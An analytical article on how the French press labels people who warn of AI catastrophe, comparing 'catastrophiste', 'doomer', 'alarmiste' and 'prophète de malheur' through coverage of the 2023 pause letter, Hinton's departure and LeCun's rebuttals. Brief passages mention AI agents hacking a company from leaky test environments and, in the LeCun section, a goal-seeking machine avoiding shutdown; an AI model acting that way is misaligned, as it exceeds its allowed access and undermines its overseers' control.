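# French press labels for people who warn of AI catastrophe: "catastrophistes", "doomers" and "prophètes de malheur"

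## What the French labels mean and whom they name

French journalists and commentators have several names for people who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could end in catastrophe. Some are older French expressions: *catastrophiste* (someone who expects catastrophe), *alarmiste* (someone who raises alarm) and *prophète de malheur* (prophet of doom). *Doomer* is a recent borrowing from English. All of them tend to be critical, but they imply different faults.

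These labels cover a mixed group of people. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are computer scientists whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, and Hinton began warning publicly about AI when he left Google in May 2023. Eliezer Yudkowsky is a writer who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Campaigners such as the French group Pause IA want AI companies to pause development of more powerful systems. Benoit (2026), in *IA : à qui profite la peur de la fin du monde ?*, an article for the news site Blast, included more people, placing engineers who resign, company heads who ask for guardrails and billionaires who quote the Apocalypse in one imaginary world, that of the "doomers".

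These people all believe that AI poses an existential risk, meaning that humanity could die out or permanently lose control of its future, but they disagree about how large the risk is. Pause IA's *Classement p(doom) des scientifiques* ranks public figures by "p(doom)", the probability they give to an AI-caused apocalypse. According to the ranking, Hinton once spoke of a 10% risk and later put the chance of a good outcome at about 50%. Yann LeCun, whom the ranking calls a "founding father" of AI along with Hinton and Bengio, thinks the disaster is less likely than an asteroid strike. Machine-learning researchers who answered a 2023 survey gave median figures between 5 and 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Pause IA cautions that the people on its list do not all define doom the same way or expect it at the same date, so their figures are not directly comparable. They also disagree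 about what should be done. The pause letter of March 2023 called for a six-month halt in training the most powerful systems, while Dario Amodei, who is on Pause IA's list, runs Anthropic, which builds such systems.

### Catastrophiste

Le Robert defines the adjective *catastrophiste* as describing someone or something that foresees catastrophes or envisages the worst. This definition doesn't imply that the forecast is wrong, but usage adds a reproach. Larousse's French–English dictionary translates the adjective as "very pessimistic", and its example is a gloomy speech about the climate. Its entry for the noun *catastrophisme* includes "ne fais pas de catastrophisme !", translated as "don't be so pessimistic!" Answering a forecast with a complaint about pessimism shifts the discussion from the evidence to the speaker's temperament.

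Quebec's language office, the OQLF, records *catastrophisme* as a nineteenth-century scientific theory that linked species extinctions to planetary cataclysms. Its supporters drew on biblical accounts such as the Flood. The theory fell out of favour but revived when researchers found that some extinctions coincided with events such as asteroid impacts. A second OQLF entry gives a modern, non-pejorative sense: behaviour based on the conviction that catastrophes are probable and that people should take measures to avoid or prepare for them. Most people who warn about AI would say this definition describes them.

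Official French usage links *catastrophiste* to ecology. In June 2023, three months after the pause letter, the Commission d'enrichissement de la langue française's *Vocabulaire de l'environnement* listed *catastrophisme* as a related term under "survivalism", next to eco-anxiety and the theory of collapse. So when *catastrophiste* appears in a French article about AI, it comes with two decades of use in arguments about the environment.

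Much of that argument goes back to the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who adopted the insult as the name of a doctrine. He presented a first version of *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002; paperback 2004) in March 2001 at a seminar on risk that the state planning commission organised with several ministries. The title means "for an enlightened catastrophism". The subtitle, "when the impossible is certain", refers to the problem that people may know a disaster is coming and still not believe it, so that it seems impossible until it happens. Dupuy started from the ideas of Ivan Illich, a critic of industrial society, and thought the precautionary principle close to self-contradictory, according to a notice of Delannoy's review in the journal *Futuribles*. As a remedy, he proposed treating the catastrophe as a fixed part of the future and judging present conduct as people looking back from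 that future would. Dupuy (2010), in *Penser les événements extrêmes*, admitted that he had chosen the name "par goût de la provocation", out of a taste for provocation.

Other scholars used the term without irony. Defilippi (2021), in *L'Horloge de la fin du monde*, treated the Doomsday Clock as a working example of picturing the worst in order to prevent it. Atomic scientists use the clock to show how close they think humanity is to destroying itself. Gillouard (2020), in *L'éthique en temps de catastrophe*, used "catastrophist" as a plain description of a family of ecological thinkers and asked whether their way of thinking moves anyone to act.

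The word's reputation suffered more from collapsology, a French movement that studies and expects the collapse of industrial civilisation. Igalens (2024) dates its short golden age from 2015, when Pablo Servigne and Raphaël Stevens published the book that launched it, to the height of the pandemic in 2020. Dupuy (2020) criticised the movement in *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*. He accepted that nobody can rule out a collapse, but called the collapsologists "catastrophistes mortifères" (deadly catastrophists) and contrasted them with "optimistes béats" (blissful optimists). Dupuy had adopted the label "catastrophiste" for himself, and the adjective distinguished the two uses.

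### Doomer and alarmiste

French borrowed the word *doomer* from English without translating it. Baba Aissa (2026), in *Ils prédisent l'apocalypse par l'IA, c'est quoi les AI doomers ?*, an explainer published by the technology site Numerama on 19 September, traced "AI doomer" to internet meme culture. The doomer meme, which spread from the forum 4chan in 2018, shows a young man in a black woollen hat, smoking, who has given up on the future. According to Baba Aissa, the term now refers to a real school of thought with adherents inside the largest AI laboratories. The meme character's resignation is a poor match for the people now called doomers. Pause IA, for example, ends its ranking with an appeal for recruits.

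The term was not new in September 2026, but it was suddenly widespread in French coverage, which Baba Aissa attributed mainly to Jacob Coxon's resignation. Ten days earlier, Baba Aissa (2026) had reported in *Il démissionne et accuse les géants de l'IA* that Coxon, who had worked as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, had announced his departure on X and accused both companies of gambling with humanity's future. Despite the term's spread, a technology site still thought its readers needed it explained. Benoit kept it in quotation marks, which let a writer use a label without endorsing it.

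The nearest native word is perhaps *alarmiste*, which has the harshest dictionary definition of these labels. Le Robert defines an *alarmiste* as a person who *intentionally* spreads alarming rumours, and refers readers to "defeatist" and "pessimist". By that definition an *alarmiste* means to frighten people, while a *catastrophiste* may be sincere and mistaken. In conversation the word can mean little more than someone who worries too loudly, but a writer can still use it to cast suspicion on a person's motives.

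### Prophète de malheur

Larousse's *prophète* entry lists *prophète de malheur* as a set phrase and translates it as "prophet of doom". The figure is biblical. In the First Book of Kings, King Ahab complains that the prophet Micaiah never foretells anything good about him, ignores his warning, and dies in the battle. In the Book of Jonah, Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall within forty days, but the city repents and God spares it, which makes Jonah furious. Dupuy contrasts the biblical prophet, a public man of great prestige whom people listen to, with Cassandra, the Trojan prophetess whom a god condemned never to be heard. By that test, Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, is closer to the biblical prophet than to Cassandra.

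Pope John XXIII used the phrase against members of his own Church when he opened the Second Vatican Council on 11 October 1962. In the official Italian text, *Solenne apertura del Concilio Ecumenico Vaticano II* (1962), he firmly disagrees with "profeti di sventura" who always announce the worst, as if the end of the world were near. A French version reproduced by the traditionalist Catholic site La Porte Latine (2020) links the phrase directly to catastrophes, with "prophètes de malheur qui annoncent toujours des catastrophes". Pope Francis later quoted the passage in *Evangelii Gaudium*. John XXIII granted that these people burned with religious zeal and did not accuse them of bad faith, but he complained that they lacked balance, saw only ruin in the present and had learned nothing from history. The word "always" is important because another warning from someone who announces disaster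 whatever the facts gives no information.

The phrase "prophètes de malheur" had entered secular debate about catastrophe well before the current warnings about AI. Thoreau (2012), reviewing an essay by the writer Régis Debray on the "good use" of catastrophes, placed Debray between the "prophètes de malheur" and the metaphysicians of disaster. In *L'IA va tous nous tuer*, a column for the media-criticism site Arrêt sur images, Prévost (2026) called Coxon's statement a "prophétie apocalyptique" and put the words "lanceur d'alerte" (whistleblower) in quotation marks. "Prophétie apocalyptique" is similar to "prophètes de malheur" and serves the same purpose.

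### Why a heeded warning looks false

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher whose *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) shaped European thinking about technology, defended prophets of doom against the usual complaint that the doom did not come. In a passage Dupuy quotes, Jonas argues that people prophesy doom to prevent it. Mocking them later because the worst did not happen would, he says, be the height of injustice, since "il se peut que leur impair soit leur mérite" (their blunder may be their merit).

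When people believe a prophecy of disaster and avert the disaster by changing what they do, the prophecy turns out false because it worked. The biblical story of Nineveh is the pure case. Dupuy calls this a self-invalidating prophecy, the opposite of a self-fulfilling one, and concludes that an effective prophet of doom has to be a false prophet.

The puzzle arises only if the warning is unconditional. Dupuy's counter-example is Bison futé, the French road-traffic service, which tells drivers how bad the jams would be if nobody changed plans. Many do change their plans, the roads stay clear, and no one calls the service a liar. Most warnings about AI are also conditional. A p(doom) of 10% leaves 90% for other outcomes. The Pause IA ranking puts the estimate of Joep Meindertsma, founder of the campaign PauseAI, at 40%, and his entry gives "we can pause" as the reason for the other 60%. Even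 Yudkowsky, one of the gloomiest people on the list, put the condition in the title of the 2025 book he wrote with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Calling these people prophets implies that they claim to know the future, which they mostly do not.

Some ecological catastrophists have presented disaster as certain. Dupuy cites the former environment minister Yves Cochet, who wrote in 2019 that globalised society was certain to collapse by about 2030 and that human beings could alter its course only marginally. Dupuy thinks this sort of certainty makes disaster more likely because it persuades people that effort is useless, and that blissful optimism has the same effect because it persuades them that effort is unnecessary. A critic quoted in *Depolitisation et effondrement* (2019) objected on political grounds that a prophecy of doom leaves no room for choice, and that a public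 that accepts the worst-case scenario has nothing left to debate.

Dupuy's own solution is for the prophet to announce a future that contains both the catastrophe, to deter people, and its avoidance, to preserve hope, with the catastrophe's weight as close to zero as possible. His model is the near miss, a disaster that did not happen but that people can still picture. It is hard to know how a minister or a newspaper editor would apply this.

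Near misses also show the limit of Jonas's argument. Dupuy writes that the world came very close to nuclear war several dozen times during and after the Cold War. Robert McNamara, the former US defence secretary, concluded from the same record that deterrence had not worked and that "we lucked out". Dupuy suspects that the near misses themselves may have kept leaders from growing complacent. A catastrophe may fail to occur because the warning worked, because the danger was imaginary or because everyone was lucky. Jonas's qualification, "may be", is therefore important. He showed that a quiet outcome does not refute the person who gave the warning, but he did not show that the person was right. A crank can cite his argument as easily as Hinton can, so one has to tell them apart by other things, such as how the harm was supposed to come about and whether anything people did in response could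 have stopped it.

This difficulty is greatest for warnings of human extinction. If such a prophecy came true, nobody would be left to credit the prophet, so every past warning of extinction that anyone can look up has not come true so far. The record would be the same whether the risk had been negligible or considerable.

### The labels compared

| Label | Literal sense | Tone | Do people apply it to themselves? | What it suggests about the person |
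|---|---|---|---|---|
| *catastrophiste* | One who foresees catastrophes | Neutral in Le Robert, a reproach in everyday phrases | Yes: Dupuy, with "éclairé" attached | Poor judgement: gloom has outrun the evidence |
| *doomer* | One who expects doom | Informal, with a trace of the meme's mockery | Pause IA's ranking uses "p(doom)" but calls nobody a doomer | A fixed outlook, or membership of a camp |
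| *alarmiste* | One who intentionally spreads alarming rumours | Hostile in the dictionary, milder in conversation | Awkward, since it would mean admitting the intent | Suspect motives, or at least exaggeration |
| *prophète de malheur* | Prophet of misfortune | Solemn and mocking at once | Jonas defends the role | A habit of announcing disaster, and a claim to know the future |

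## The pause letter and Hinton's departure in the French press, 2023

French newspapers had already covered a wave of warnings about AI before 2023. In a study published in 2025, media researchers analysed 13,795 articles that nine national titles, including Les Echos, Le Figaro, Le Monde and Libération, ran between January 2012 and June 2022. They found that the risks of AI became a prominent subject in 2015 and link the change to an open letter about autonomous weapons, whose supporters included the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Both had also signed a more general letter that January asking for research on how to avoid AI's pitfalls.

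The researchers looked for frames, which are ways of selecting and wording an issue in a news text so that some causes, judgements and remedies stand out. Their software cut the articles into short segments and grouped those whose words occurred together more often than chance would explain. The researchers treated each group as a frame and checked which were over-represented in each year's coverage. Governments and technology companies supplied most of the frames. Coverage jumped in 2018, when President Macron announced a national AI strategy. Talk of the apocalypse was easier to find on Facebook, where from 2016 it made up about 5% of the material on AI. Most of it came from pages and groups about mysticism or literature.

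This method can't measure how the labels were used. The collection stops five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so it misses the whole 2023 debate. Even a later collection wouldn't be enough, because grouping words only identifies topics. A cluster containing "experts" and "danger" doesn't show whether a journalist called anyone a *catastrophiste* or was quoting an opponent who did. Finding that out requires reading individual articles.

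### The pause letter

The pause letter became news on 29 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had published it about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most powerful model. Les Echos printed a French translation, *Lettre ouverte des 1100 personnalités*. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't quickly agree to pause. The laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit.

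The signatories asked whether people should let machines flood the news with propaganda, automate even fulfilling jobs, develop non-human minds that might one day replace us, or risk losing control of civilisation. The printed text doesn't mention extinction. The signatories said they were not proposing a pause in AI development as a whole, and they ended by looking forward to a long "été de l'IA", an AI summer in which everyone enjoys the benefits of existing systems. They used the word "catastrophiques" to describe the possible effects of other technologies that society has paused before.

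More than a thousand people had signed the letter by the first day, and the total later passed 30,000. Signatories listed by Mila (2023), the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook; Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak; and Rachel Bronson, president of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which sets the Doomsday Clock.

Les Echos called the people behind the letter "personnalités" (well-known figures). One of its news headlines had "Elon Musk et des experts" calling for a pause, and another described the letter as a "lettre ouverte choc" (a shock open letter), which dramatised the document without characterising the people behind it. Manila Bulletin's *Musk and experts call for halt in 'giant AI experiments'* (2023), an English-language report filed from Paris, opened with almost the same words, "Billionaire mogul Elon Musk and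 a range of experts". Perrigo's report for Time magazine, *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (2023), also led with Musk. The word "expert" gives a warning some authority, but putting Musk first weakens that authority for readers who distrust him, because a letter from Bengio and Russell starts to look like Musk's.

In a column from the spring of 2023, soon after Italy's data-protection authority had blocked ChatGPT, the philosopher Gaspard Koenig first described the pause letter's signatories as researchers and thinkers of world standing, naming Bengio, Russell and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. A few paragraphs later he called them "Musk et sa bande" (Musk and his gang) and said their fears were exaggerated. He called the idea of a conscious AI that destroys all life on Earth a "vieux fantasme" (old fantasy) from science fiction. He attributed it to the work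 of Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark, which the letter cited, and dismissed both men as astrophysicists fond of extreme scenarios, although Tegmark is a physicist and Bostrom a philosopher.

Koenig's main argument was that a mind needs a body. He drew on the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who holds that people can give things meaning and make decisions because they are flesh and blood. Koenig concluded that a superintelligence without a body would have no purposes and so could not want good or evil. But the French text of the letter doesn't mention consciousness or malice, and a system could do great damage while pursuing a goal that somebody gave it. Koenig himself thought that chatbots were destroying the idea of truth, called them a "bombe nucléaire cognitive" (a cognitive nuclear bomb) and wanted governments to act quickly. If *catastrophiste* just means someone who foresees a catastrophe,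 the word fits Koenig about as well as it fits the people he was mocking.

Another French-language opinion piece, Globernance's *Moratoire artificiel* (2023), suspected an "alliance des perdants" among companies that were losing the race and wanted it to slow down. The writer didn't think this suspicion settled the matter, since a pause would also help the companies that already had the models, but found it frightening that some of the signatories might one day direct AI.

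In May, a word close to *prophète de malheur* appeared in Le Point, a weekly magazine that brought Harari together for a debate with the French computer scientist Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta. Grallet and Pons (2023) wrote in the English version, *Yuval Noah Harari (Sapiens) versus Yann Le Cun (Meta) on artificial intelligence*, that LeCun saw in the letter "only an outcry from doomsayers". They were summarising his opinion rather than quoting him, so the word could be theirs or his. "Doomsayers" could translate either *prophètes de malheur* or *catastrophistes*. The same introduction credits the letter to nearly 30,000 "researchers", but many signatories, including Musk, were not researchers.

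### Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google became public on 1 May 2023. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) quoted his explanation that he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google". He denied having left to criticise the company, which he said had acted very responsibly. According to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he left partly because of his age, which was 75. He had also changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence.

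Much of what Hinton told the New York Times concerned nearer dangers. He said that fake text and images would leave ordinary people unable to tell what was true, and that AI might take away more than the drudgery in people's jobs. He found it hard to see how to stop bad actors from misusing the technology. Hinton was still at Google when the pause letter came out and had not signed it, as AFP noted. But he now took a position close to that of the signatories, saying that scientists shouldn't scale these systems up until they knew whether they could control them.

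French headlines presented Hinton differently from the people who signed the pause letter. AFP's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google to warn of the tech's dangers* (2023) appeared on a French language-learning site under a headline about "le 'parrain' de l'intelligence artificielle" (the godfather of AI). Le Point ran a piece on the five dangers of AI according to Hinton, "un de ses pionniers" (one of its pioneers). Both labels refer to what he had built, and they encourage readers to take his warning as expert testimony, perhaps even as a confession. The signatories were called "experts" and "personnalités" (public figures), which gives their warning less weight.

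Scientific standing alone doesn't explain the difference. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and LeCun, but was counted in Musk's "gang" after signing the letter. Hinton spoke alone and had given up a senior job to do so, which made him harder to treat as part of a group. Bengio got similar respect when his name came first. In November 2023, Le Monde introduced him and thirteen co-signatories as "spécialistes de l'intelligence artificielle" when it published their op-ed on the European Union's planned AI law, *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l'intelligence artificielle*.

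Hinton was respected, but other researchers still criticized him. Fortune (2023) quoted Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whom Google had forced out. She said Hinton was "skipping over" harms such as discrimination and hate speech, which were already hurting people, "to worry about something farther off". Mitchell objected to his priorities without treating him as a prophet or a crank.

On the technology site Clubic, Loupia (2026), in *Et si le monde se portait mieux sans IA*, still called Hinton "un pionnier de la discipline" (a pioneer of the field) in the headline. The summary beneath it says that he "annonce" (announces) an AI "Tchernobyl" for this year or next, a huge failure of the power grid or the banks. A few days earlier, Booth (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton*, for the Guardian, reported his warning that such an incident *could* happen. The change from "could"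 to "announces" makes his forecast read as a prophecy, even under a respectful headline. British television has distinguished more sharply between Hinton and others who share his fears. Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, for Channel 4 News, gave Hinton his usual title and called Anthropic's chief executive "Doomer Dario".

### The extinction statement

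On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed this one, as did Bengio and more than a hundred other professors of AI, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and other leaders of the companies building the most powerful systems. Unlike the pause letter, which made a detailed demand and did not mention extinction, the statement demanded nothing specific, which is probably why the heads of companies could sign it.

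The Egyptian daily Le Progrès Égyptien used neutral language in its French-language report, *Intelligence artificielle des experts sonnent l'alarme*. It described the signatories as "chefs d'entreprise" and "experts", and Hinton as someone regarded as "l'un des pères fondateurs" of AI. It put "extinction" in quotation marks, labelled no one and quoted no opponent. It also reported that Hinton told the New York Times that advances in AI carry "de profonds risques pour la société et l'humanité". Those words are nearly identical to the opening of the pause letter, so the writer may have conflated the two warnings.

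| Date in 2023 | Text | Word for those who warn | Whose word | Opponent given space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 March (misprinted as 2022) | Les Echos, *Lettre ouverte des 1100 personnalités* | "personnalités" | The newspaper's | None, since it prints the letter itself |
| Late March | Les Echos, headline on "Elon Musk et des experts" | "experts" | The newspaper's | Headline only |
| 29 March | Manila Bulletin, *Musk and experts call for halt*, filed from Paris | "experts" | The reporter's | None in the opening |
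| Spring | Koenig's column | "pétitionnaires", then "Musk et sa bande" | The columnist's | Koenig is the opponent |
| Spring | Globernance, *Moratoire artificiel* | "alliance des perdants" | The opinion writer's | The writer is a critic |
| 2 May | AFP, *'Godfather of AI' quits Google*, with a French headline | "godfather", "parrain" | A nickname the agency passes on | None in the opening |
| May | Le Point, *Les 5 dangers de l'IA selon Geoffrey Hinton* | "un de ses pionniers" | The magazine's | Headline only |
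| May | Grallet and Pons, Harari–LeCun debate in Le Point | "doomsayers" (English version) | The reporters', giving LeCun's view | LeCun, on equal terms with Harari |
| End of May | Le Progrès Égyptien, *des experts sonnent l'alarme* | "experts"; Hinton "l'un des pères fondateurs" | The reporter's | None |
| November | Bengio and colleagues, op-ed in Le Monde | "spécialistes" | The newspaper's | None, since it is an op-ed |

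The only doom word in the ten texts comes from Le Point, whose reporters used it to convey LeCun's view. The other unflattering descriptions come from opinion writers. Ten texts are too few to show how often the French press used any of these words, and none of them is a news report from Le Monde, Libération, Le Figaro or L'Express.

### LeCun's case against the warnings

LeCun was the best-known French opponent of the warnings, and he had won the same prize as Hinton and Bengio, so he could not be accused of ignorance. In the Le Point debate he said there was "no question" that machines would one day be at least as intelligent as humans. But he saw no reason why intelligence should bring a wish to rule, and he expected such machines to serve people. He called it "ridiculous" to think that a superintelligent system would take over the world the minute someone switched it on. He expected companies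 to deploy large systems slowly, with governments and the public watching.

He also thought that slowing down had drawbacks. He said the printing press brought religious conflict to Europe but also the Enlightenment and democracy, while the Ottoman Empire prohibited printing and fell behind. He expected AI to bring a "new Renaissance" in the same way. He worried that a single company might own the systems through which everyone gets their information. He wanted these systems to be open and built by huge numbers of people, like Wikipedia, and he accepted that products should be certified before public release.

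Harari replied that earlier tools could not make decisions. When LeCun compared AI to a knife, which can be used to cook or to kill, Harari pointed out that a knife doesn't choose how it is used. Printing had also fed wars of religion, but those wars could not have destroyed humanity, whereas a similar conflict fought with AI and nuclear bombs might. Harari mainly feared that machines able to win people's trust could take over the conversation on which democracy depends, and he thought societies needed time to respond. "Doomsayer" was an odd label for him, since he also told LeCun that AI could be wonderful in the right hands.

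Harari and LeCun disagreed mainly about whether people would be able to correct their mistakes. Harari argued that social media algorithms such as Facebook's had helped elect Donald Trump, and that changing them afterwards couldn't undo the election. LeCun replied that developers measure the effects of what they deploy and correct the bad ones, as Facebook had done when it redesigned its news feed. LeCun's approach works well for faults that show up early and do limited damage. It works much less well for a system that hides its faults or causes irreversible harm, which is what worries Hinton and Bengio.

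LeCun also expected machines that plan towards goals to have something like emotions, because fear is largely the anticipation of a bad outcome and drives people to look for ways out. That makes his confidence harder to share, because such a machine might treat being switched off as a bad outcome and try to avoid it, without any desire to dominate anyone. LeCun could answer that its designers would choose its goals, but his comparison with printing doesn't address whether they can do so reliably.

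Bengio had answered the charge of gloom in a blog post about the letter, *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, where he described himself as "fundamentally optimistic" that technology could help with humanity's great challenges. He had signed because machines could now pass for human in conversation, which others could exploit for political ends, and because more powerful tools might concentrate power in a few hands. LeCun also worried about concentrated power, but he saw it as a reason to publish the models rather than to slow down. At the Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June, Bengio and Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and LeCun argued that it doesn't. Ynetnews' analysis of the debate, *'Trust me, I'm an AI expert'*, complained that LeCun was asking the public to trust him, although other experts had been just as sure of inventions that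 later killed people.

LeCun's language hardened during 2023. In June he attacked the claim itself, telling the BBC in Paris that talk of an existential threat was "preposterously ridiculous" (Digital Trends, *AI 'godfather' says fears of existential threat are overblown*; Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). Both headlines called him a godfather of AI, a title also given to Hinton, so it could not help readers choose between them. By October he was attacking motives. According to Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023), he accused Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei of "fear-mongering" to serve their own interests. The term is close to the dictionary sense of *alarmiste*, someone who spreads alarm on purpose. In the same attack, LeCun predicted a "catastrophe" in which a handful of companies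 would control AI.

Another French researcher, François Chollet, used religious language. The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn* quotes him describing "AI doomers" as one of several "eschatological cults", or cults about the end of the world. He and LeCun were reacting to posts on the PauseAI campaign's chat server, where members described months of grief and trouble eating or sleeping.

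In 2026 LeCun again compared AI to the printing press at VivaTech, the Paris technology fair. He called anyone who wanted to block AI as too dangerous a "medieval obscurantist", according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. That autumn he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that Amodei was "completely deluded" and that some people in AI laboratories suffered from "paranoia". OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and LeCun blamed the engineers for keeping the agents in "leaky" test environments. In his view, such incidents were entirely preventable. He may well be right about the cause, but many of the people he mocks are also warning about accidents that competent people could have prevented and didn't.

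In November 2026 Hinton said humanity might turn out to have been better off never developing AI, Booth reported. A month earlier, LeCun had told Forlini that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

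## "Doomers" against "techno-optimistes": the debate told as two camps

Hinton and LeCun are easy to cast as leaders of two opposing sides. French writers were already describing the AI debate as a contest in 2023, but they named and divided the sides differently.

On 13 June 2023, two weeks after the extinction statement, Le Monde published an article on the utopian ideas behind AI, *Derrière l'intelligence artificielle, le retour d'utopies technologiques* (Piquard, 2023). It attributes "accents prométhéens, voire messianiques" (Promethean, even messianic tones) to Sam Altman and Elon Musk. The article opens with a speech Altman gave in Toronto that May, in which he said people had lost their optimism about the future and had a duty to revive it by using technology to create abundance. "Les voix critiques" (critical voices) on the other side thought the ideas behind such talk were dangerous.

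Those ideas included transhumanism, which aims to improve human bodies and minds through technology, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the welfare of people in the distant future. Piquard grouped longtermists with the utopians, whereas later accounts usually put them among the doomers because they care so much about preventing extinction. Altman, Piquard's leading example of a utopian, had just signed the extinction statement.

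### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

The American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave one side a name that its members could use for themselves. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on 16 October, Andreessen (2023) wrote, "It is time to be Techno-Optimists". He argued that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that only technology can sustain it forever, because rich countries are losing population and resources are limited. He called AI a "universal problem solver" that could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics. He concluded that slowing AI down would cause preventable deaths, which he called "a form of murder".

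This reasoning leaves out any deaths that AI might cause. A 10% risk of extinction, the figure Hinton once gave, amounts to an expected 800 million deaths. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, so that is about thirteen years' worth of deaths. Andreessen's accusation of murder therefore persuades only people who already think the danger is negligible, because anyone who believed the 10% figure could use his method to justify a long delay, provided the delay removed the risk.

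Andreessen said he believed in neither utopia nor apocalypse. His opponents included many people who had never predicted an apocalypse. The British magazine Prospect quoted ideas he condemned, including "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and the precautionary principle.

### Altman's dismissal

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, and he returned within days. English-language journalists soon described the crisis as a war between camps. The Economist's *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world* (2023) carried the strapline "Doomers and boomers are fighting for AI dominance". Goudarzi (2023) covered the story in *A tale of two camps* for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and Lichtenberg (2023), writing for Fortune, placed Andreessen the "techno-optimist" among accelerationists and doomers. Accelerationists want technology to advance as fast as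 possible, and many of them use the tag "e/acc", short for "effective accelerationism". A commentary from the University of Edinburgh used "AI boomers" and "techno-optimists" for the same people.

The French technology newsletter Cafétech explained the dispute that weekend without naming camps or mentioning doomers, though one newsletter can't represent the French press. Its *Coup de tonnerre chez OpenAI* contrasted Altman, engaged in "une course de vitesse et une course aux fonds" (a race for speed and a race for funds), with the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who wanted "une approche plus prudente" (a more cautious approach). Both men wanted to build a general AI able to learn and perform any task, but Altman favoured the commercial route and had spoken of at least $100 billion in investment, while Sutskever put scientific research first.

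A year later, Le Monde diplomatique described the crisis as a clash between two ideologies, "altruisme efficace" and "accélérationnisme efficace" (Chaix, Lehuger and Sapey-Triomphe, 2024, *Pourquoi l’intelligence artificielle voit Barack Obama blanc*). Effective altruism is a movement concerned with using resources to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity. According to Chaix and colleagues, the altruists tried to remove the accelerationists because they feared the accelerationists would lead humanity to its ruin. They also wrote that the two ideologies were opposed on the surface but "en réalité pas si éloignées" (not really so far apart).

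This account is more definite about motives than the reports from November 2023. The board had officially complained that Altman was not always honest with it, and The Economist called the reasons for its loss of confidence unclear. The magazine also saw a commercial divide between the doomers, who were well-funded early movers with proprietary models, and the boomers, who were more likely to be firms trying to catch up. By that test OpenAI was a doomer company, even though its board had just dismissed Altman, its chief executive, and was rumoured to have done so because he was moving too fast.

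### Two currents from Silicon Valley

*Les risques de l'IA* (Pajot, 2024), a study published in June 2024 by the French foreign-policy institute Ifri, uses "techno-optimiste" and "doomers" on the same page. Pajot examined the stories people tell about AI and the interests behind them. He identified two main currents, both from Silicon Valley, one "techno-enthousiaste voire solutionniste", the other "pessimiste voire alarmiste". Solutionism, a concept he took from the writer Evgeny Morozov, is the belief that a new technology can solve any problem. *Voire* means "or even", so each current has a mild name and one that suggests excess, which makes his wording fairly even-handed.

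He then compared "accélérationnistes efficaces" with "altruistes efficaces ou pessimistes", and gave "effective altruists ou doomers" as the English terms. The second label groups members of a movement with people who make a forecast. Hinton came to his fears by comparing digital and human intelligence, and a person can share them without being an effective altruist. "Pessimiste" is also much weaker than "doomer", since it can describe someone who expects a bad harvest. In a footnote, Pajot called Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had joined the US AI Safety Institute, a "pessimiste", in quotation marks. The American headline he cited used "AI doomer".

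Pajot observed that the same people may tell both stories. He named Altman and Musk, who made alarming statements while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do the same cognitive tasks as a human brain. Both stories depend on the idea of the singularity, the point at which AI would surpass all human abilities. People who expect it can imagine abundance or extinction, and may talk about either depending on the audience. Pajot thought public discussion followed these changes of tone, leaning towards the "techno-optimiste" side one year and the "alarmiste" side the next. He also questioned whether the warnings were sincere.

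Critics even use some of the same insults for both camps. Pajot described the optimists as flirting with messianism and their opponents' warnings as almost "apocalyptiques et messianiques", while Piquard had used "messianiques" of Altman and Musk. In a follow-up study written after Donald Trump's return to office, Pajot (2025) called solutionism the "socle commun" (common foundation) of most of the technology elite. By then he was more worried about what these people shared than about their disagreement over doom.

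### One headline in French

On 15 September 2026 Euronews published a guide to the dispute in about a dozen languages. The headline of the English version, *Doomers vs boosters* (2026), included the phrase "who's who in the global fight over the risks of AI". The French version was *Les alarmistes face aux partisans* (2026), or "alarmists against supporters". The Italian version, *Doomers contro boosters* (2026), kept both English words, as did the web addresses of the German and Spanish versions.

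The French headline is easier to understand because *alarmiste* needs no explanation. But *alarmiste* carries a hint of frightening people on purpose, which "doomer" lacks. It also loses the scale of the danger, since people can be alarmist about a bank or a bridge. The meme's dark humour, which had allowed some people to call themselves doomers, is lost too.

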